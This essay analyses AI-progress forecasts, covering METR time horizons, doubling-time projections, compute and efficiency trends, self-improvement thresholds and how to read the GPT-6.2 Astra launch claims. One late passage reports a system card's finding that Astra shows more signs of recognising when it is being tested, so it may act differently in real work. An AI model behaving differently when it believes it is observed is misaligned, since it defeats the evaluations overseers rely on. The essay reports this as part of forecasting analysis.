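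Respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT was doing so by the end of 2022. They also expected AI to drive trucks better than people by 2027. A company began hauling freight without drivers on a few routes in Texas in 2025, so that forecast may turn out about right or a little early. Unlike a system that only has to produce text, a self-driving truck has to handle roadworks and bad weather, and its mistakes can kill people.

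Dates for AGI are much harder to score. The AI Impacts medians have never been earlier than 2042, so nobody can say yet that they were too early. A date like Musk's can be proved wrong within two years. Almost all the AGI dates that can be checked so far therefore come from people who expected it very soon, and those dates were wrong unless one accepts Greg Brockman's view that OpenAI has already reached AGI. They would have been just as wrong whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2080, so their failure doesn't show that later forecasts are more accurate.

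Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, thought that most earlier AI forecasts had not been very effective, probably because so many were about something as vague as machine intelligence. Their exception comes from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997. Chess had a rating scale that applied to both people and machines, but nothing similar exists for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also notes that experts can't have a track record of predicting something that has never happened.

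### Jumps after announcements

In early 2022 the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI was around 2042. Within a couple of months it had fallen to before 2030, as Google announced the language model PaLM and DeepMind announced Gato, a single network that could play video games, describe pictures and control a robot arm. Four years later the median was still 2028. Forecasters may have overreacted to the announcements, since Gato led to little, but subsequent models gave them no reason to return to their earlier estimate.

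The AI Impacts date changed in much the same way after ChatGPT. It moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey and another five years earlier in the next one. A forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next year should do it now, so good forecasts should move later about as often as earlier. They should even drift slightly later as time passes, because the earliest possible dates drop out. The AI Impacts date has moved earlier all three times. This would happen by chance one time in eight, so it is only weak evidence that researchers react too slowly.

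Individual forecasters can move their predicted dates later and then earlier again. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, became known for a scenario set in 2027. By November 2025 he was saying "around 2030". A year later, after METR's report on Anthropic, he wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Christiano and METR's Ajeya Cotra also expressed alarm in the same weeks. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, for the magazine Defense One, that some experts now thought superintelligence was possible within a year.

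Much of the evidence behind this latest change in forecasts is not public. Mother Jones also notes that the people giving the warnings belong to a small circle, most of whom still expect the worst dangers to be years rather than months away. Several of them changing their minds in one month is therefore weaker evidence than if the same number of strangers had done so. Cotra herself said the debate most needed more and better concrete evidence. Kokotajlo had earlier moved his forecast to 2030 and kept it there for about a year. His new date can be checked within 13 months.

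## Projecting the pace forward

Most forecasts of when AI will be able to do something start from a trend. The trend may be METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or a laboratory's pretraining loss, but the argument is the same:

1. Measured progress has been regular.
2. Whatever drove the progress will continue.
3. The measure tracks the ability that the forecaster cares about.
4. Therefore the ability will arrive when the trend reaches the level it requires.

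The last step is only arithmetic, so most disagreements are about the first three.

### When a model could do a month of work

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will complete tasks that take a skilled person a working month, or about 167 hours. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and gave it a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. To reach a month, the horizon has to double this many times:

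log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4

The date then depends on the doubling time. METR's fastest estimate is 89 days. The ECI implies about four months, and the average since 2019 is close to 207 days.

| Doubling time | 50% success, starting from 16 hours | 80% success, starting from 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (January 2027) | 16 months (July 2027) |
| 4 months | 13.5 months (about May 2027) | 21.5 months (about January 2028) |
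| 207 days | 23 months (February 2028) | 37 months (April 2029) |

Few employers would give a month's work to someone who fails half the time. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was only about four hours, so a one-month horizon at 80% reliability is 5.4 doublings away. That is two more doublings than at 50% reliability, which adds six months at the fastest rate and 14 at the slowest.

The starting point is also uncertain. If Mythos Preview's true 50% horizon was 32 hours rather than 16, every date in the middle column moves one doubling time earlier. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 3.5 doublings wide, about the distance from 16 hours to a month.

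### How regular progress has been

METR's horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, but the rate has varied. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gave doubling times of about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. In January 2026, METR's fit from 2024 onward gave 89 days, using more tasks and several newer models. Greenblatt had found some of the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 fairly convincing. Those arguments could have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon on METR's tasks at the time was a little over two hours.

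The amount of progress behind a tenfold rise in time horizon can depend on where the rise starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. A model therefore needs to improve much less to raise its horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours.

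Leading models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes. This could explain some of the apparent speed-up in 2024. But the horizon kept growing quickly afterwards, reaching 5.9 hours with GPT-5.2 ten months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is a doubling about every 113 days. Fithian's correction is a reason to distrust rates that include 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't explain away the recent pace.

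METR's finding that Anthropic has sped up is harder to fit into a regular trend, partly because the estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate applies to one company. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the whole frontier had sped up by 1.4 times, a doubling time of 130 days would fall to 93, close to the fastest row of the table.

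The first premise is therefore only approximately true. Growth has been exponential for years, but the doubling time is uncertain by a factor of about two, which is enough to move the projected date for the month-long task from early 2027 to early 2028.

### Computing power and better methods

Most of the progress has come from more training compute and more efficient algorithms. Training compute for the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned. Algorithmic efficiency has also improved, meaning that researchers can get the same result from less compute. If efficiency triples in a year, a laboratory can match last year's model with a third of the compute.

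Estimates of this second driver vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several. A 2024 estimate for pretraining alone was threefold a year, and two estimates for the whole of training and use were 3.5-fold and tenfold. Aaron Scher, an AI safety researcher, has argued that "catch-up" progress might be as fast as 60-fold a year.

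Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher's figure describes how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls after a laboratory first reaches that level. A later developer can train a small model on the answers of a stronger one, which takes far fewer resources than working out how to build the stronger one. Such savings don't advance the frontier at the same rate.

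Cunningham and colleagues cite research estimating that pretraining efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale. Some new methods help only in very large training runs, so anyone who measures them on small models will miss most of the gain. Since 2024 the laboratories have also published little about the compute used to train their models, so recent estimates are weakly supported.

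Falling prices give another measure of the pace. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports Epoch's finding that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has dropped by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or roughly thirteenfold a year. Algorithmic efficiency alone can't account for this drop, because customers' costs also depend on chip prices and laboratories' profit margins.

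The ECI offers a rough check on which estimates fit the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues calculate from Epoch's data that the index rises by about 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of 2.72. If better methods count the same as more compute, then:

yearly ECI gain ≈ 6.5 × ln(growth in compute × growth in efficiency)

If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the formula gives 6.5 × ln 15, or 17.6 points a year, with 10.5 from compute and 7.1 from efficiency. Epoch observed a rate of 14 or 15. Tenfold efficiency growth would imply 25 points a year, and 60-fold would imply 37, so the highest estimates of efficiency growth don't describe frontier models. This check is imperfect because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the 6.5 may include some of the effect of better methods.

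On these numbers, progress would slow to about 40% of its current pace if training compute stopped growing while efficiency continued to triple. The wait for month-long tasks at 50% reliability would then increase from 13.5 months to 33. Efficiency gains might also slow, since laboratories need large runs to learn which methods work at scale.

### How long computing can keep growing

Epoch AI argues in *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, that current growth in compute can continue to the end of the decade. It expects the largest models of 2030 to use about 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, in line with fourfold growth each year for five years. The hardware for such a training run would cost around $200 billion, close to 1% of yearly US output, and would need gigawatts of power, approaching the average demand of a large city.

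Epoch sees no single obstacle likely to stop this. Laboratories can spread training over several data centres to ease the strain on local power grids. Human-written text is becoming scarce, but models can generate material for each other's training, particularly in reasoning. If laboratories' revenue keeps tripling each year, it will exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, which could justify the investment. Epoch thinks a slowdown is more likely to come from nervous investors, strict regulation, or shortages of chips or power.

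The supply of chips limits how long the trend can last. Epoch estimated that a frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity, and that capacity would grow 2.3-fold a year. If training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, their share nearly doubles annually, and one run would use a quarter of all capacity by early 2029 and all of it by early 2031. In more recent estimates, capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, which would delay the one-quarter mark until about 2033. The trend could therefore last until 2030, but probably not much longer unless chip production speeds up again.

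Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. He is mainly concerned that laboratories have been getting cheap gains from reinforcement learning that they can't repeat. Suppose, for illustration, that reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a model's training cost. Spending ten times as much on it raises the total by only 9%. A second tenfold increase brings the total to about twice the original, and a third brings it to about 11 times the original. If each increase improves the model by the same amount, the third improvement costs 100 times as much as the first.

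If the 2026 improvement in OpenAI's pretraining loss is real, it counts against Ord's forecast because it came from a part of training other than reinforcement learning, though it doesn't remove the limit on reinforcement learning itself. Laboratories may have found another source of gains just as reinforcement learning was becoming expensive, and the trend can stay smooth only as long as they keep finding new ones.

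Politics has become a more serious risk since Epoch wrote its report. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, less than half the price of Epoch's 2030 cluster. After the November elections, Senator Bernie Sanders and newly elected Democrats called for a national moratorium on data centres. Linford reports that the Nasdaq 100 lost about $1.8 trillion after votes on data centres that week.

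Demand from customers also looked weaker. Linford cites figures from Ramp, which manages business spending, showing that its customers' AI spending barely grew in August and September even though they used more AI. Two months of data from one company can't show that investment will fall. But the laboratories rely on investors to pay for data centres years before revenue arrives, so even a temporary loss of confidence could delay the next large training runs.

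### When AI speeds up its own development

If AI makes research faster, progress could continue or accelerate after computing growth slows. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong this feedback would have to be. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that better models could keep going by themselves, without any growth in staff or computing. After some simplification, it requires that:

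r × u × s > 1

Here r, the return to research, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The uplift, u, is how much research effort rises when the best model gains one ECI point. The last term, s, converts growth in efficiency back into ECI points.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so r is 1, and they set s to 6.5. The condition then holds if u is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that threshold, a model that is one point better raises research effort by 15%, the extra research raises efficiency by 15%, and the higher efficiency makes the next model one point better. The cycle can then repeat without additional researchers or chips.

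Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual uplift is about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the estimate assumes that AI gave researchers no net help when the older model came out and that a later model made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as the staff reported. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If staff were only twice as productive, the uplift would be about 4% a point.

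They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but seems to be strengthening. Different values for several inputs could change this result. If efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the estimated uplift. But tenfold growth doesn't fit the ECI's actual rise unless s is much lower than 6.5, and lowering s until the formula gives 14 points a year brings the threshold back to about 13%.

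Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If the extra effort did not make efficiency grow faster, the return to research would be lower and the threshold higher.

The informal polls at Anthropic are more recent but much weaker evidence. In them, self-reported productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the best internal model. If research effort had really doubled, it would pass the 15% threshold as long as the internal model was less than 4.5 ECI points above Mythos 5.

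Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be short. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total computing by 45%. Making it infinitely efficient reduces the total by half, and then progress stops until somebody improves the other process. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent with a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot can quickly clear the low branches, but its early success is weak evidence of how it will do with the rest of the tree.

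In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists write that the least certain link is the extent to which better models would speed up algorithmic progress. They consider shortages of data, compute and experiments, but don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The Indian Express reports that METR's later investigation at Anthropic found no evidence of significant bottlenecks. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, which makes the finding hard for outsiders to assess.

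The AI Futures Project builds its forecasts from more detailed assumptions. Its model uses METR's horizon to estimate when AI could do all of a laboratory's coding. It then accounts for growth in computing and staff, and for AI's ability to choose worthwhile experiments. In April 2026 the group estimated that the horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months.

Forecasters also have to decide whether later doublings will come faster, and this choice can dominate the result. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. AI models would then reach month-long tasks at 50% reliability after 12 months, only slightly sooner than the 13.5 months under a constant doubling time. But an infinite number of doublings would take only 40 months in total, so by July 2029 the horizon would be infinite and AI models could match people on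 tasks of any length. Data from the next year might not distinguish this forecast from an ordinary exponential.

### Whether the tests track the work

The third premise is the weakest. Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of them, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own index, the ECI, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. A forecaster can predict next year's ECI correctly and still not know whether an employer could rely on the model.

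Naam puts the time horizon of OpenAI's agents at 16 minutes at 80% success. Getting from there to a working month takes 9.3 doublings. Starting in October 2026, the agents would get there in January 2029 at the fastest rate, in November 2029 at four months per doubling, and in early 2032 at the slowest rate. These dates are for tasks in OpenAI's own research, which are harder than those in METR's tests.

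Real work may not always lag the benchmarks by the same factor, so a forecaster may not be able to account for the lag by adding a fixed delay. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising code and proving theorems, from the broader abilities that most of the economy needs. Narrow abilities are enough to improve AI research, so they could accelerate for some time while broad ones grew at the old rate, and the delay would keep getting longer.

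A survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is consistent with a long delay. Nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. These results may reflect companies' slowness to adopt useful tools as well as the limits of the models.

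Trend-based forecasts can also be too conservative about abilities that models don't yet have. In September 2025, *AI in 2030* cited unaided proof of a substantial new theorem as an example of a task where scaling had brought little improvement. OpenAI's mathematics results came within about a year. Epoch had warned that such breakthroughs are inherently hard to predict, and that its method could not predict when AI would match skilled people at every mental task.

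### The range to 2030

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), considers three plausible paths to 2030 without choosing among them. Progress could slow or stop because of shortages of data or energy, continue at recent rates, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries, so a few unusually cautious authors do not account for the wide range.

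Their February 2026 report said that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested the following month, had an 80% time horizon about eight times as long. METR's work at Anthropic also makes the third path look more likely. But although there is evidence that AI is speeding up research, chips, power and money are still limited, and a period of acceleration could end in a plateau.

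A range this wide can still be useful for planning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the research organisation RAND, recommends preparing for several plausible futures and deciding in advance what evidence would force a change of plan. It suggests two triggers: AI independently completing software projects that last several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

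### Reading an announcement: GPT-6.2 Astra

Before changing a forecast because of an announcement, a forecaster should find out which test and harness produced the result, who checked it, how far it departs from the earlier trend, and what the company may have withheld. OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 is a good example, because few of the published figures should change a forecast, even though most sound impressive.

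OpenAI's main claim was that Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, where Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks. The benchmark gives partial credit for unfinished work, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI ran Astra at its "xhigh" effort setting and compared it with Fable at maximum effort.

The missing tasks could account for much of the lead. If Astra averaged 50% overall and got full marks on those nine, it would average 46% on the other 113, and its lead would shrink to 1.5 points. If Astra had done badly on the nine, its lead on the shared tasks would be larger than OpenAI reported. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing Astra's average on the 113 tasks.

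These are OpenAI's own claims, and Hong's test is the most useful outside check so far. It confirms that Astra is one of the two leading models on the ECI, but also that it does not do Epoch's work to an employee's standard. Neither result is surprising, and a forecaster who already believed that models do better on benchmarks than in jobs learns very little from them.

GPT-6 Astra is a better baseline than a rival model for judging whether its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, departs from the trend. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days later. At 14 points a year, the best ECI score should rise by about three points in that time. This would add roughly seven percentage points on a benchmark of average steepness where models score around 50%. OpenAI reports gains of 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam and 6.2 on GDPval v2, its own test of professional work, which are both about what a steady trend would produce.

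The fall in cost looks more unusual, but this may be specific to the benchmark that OpenAI chose for its headline. OpenAI says that Astra cost less than a third as much as its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam. On Epoch's price trend, reaching a fixed score should cost about 59% as much after 75 days. On GDPval v2, Astra produced 22% fewer tokens at a 20% lower price, so its output cost about 62% as much as before, almost exactly on trend.

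A single release is also limited evidence about acceleration. Suppose a forecaster gives equal odds that the ECI is still rising by 14 points a year and that the rate has doubled to 28. Over 75 days, the ECI would rise by about three points at the slower rate and six at the faster one. With typical measurement error, an observed gain of three points would be about four times as likely at the slower rate. The forecaster should then be roughly 80% confident that the pace has not doubled, and would need several more releases to be sure.

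A claim far outside the trend needs stronger checks. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic said he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He published four pages of explanation and about 17 million lines of code. Xinhua reported on 1 December that the formal verification had been confirmed but that human mathematicians had not yet reviewed the proof. If they accept it, forecasters will have good reason to move their dates for advanced mathematics, but much less reason to change forecasts about office work.

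OpenAI's unreleased models matter more for the pace of research than Astra's scores do. Astra is the first model OpenAI has released outside the company with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement in its system card, the safety report that accompanies the model. An unreleased model could have reached the same level earlier. Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the card also reports more signs that Astra can tell when it is being tested. A model that recognises tests may behave differently when doing real work.

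The public version of Anthropic's August risk report was accurate but left out what a forecaster most needs. In it, Anthropic acknowledged a substantial speed-up from AI but put it below a doubling. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below twofold, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.
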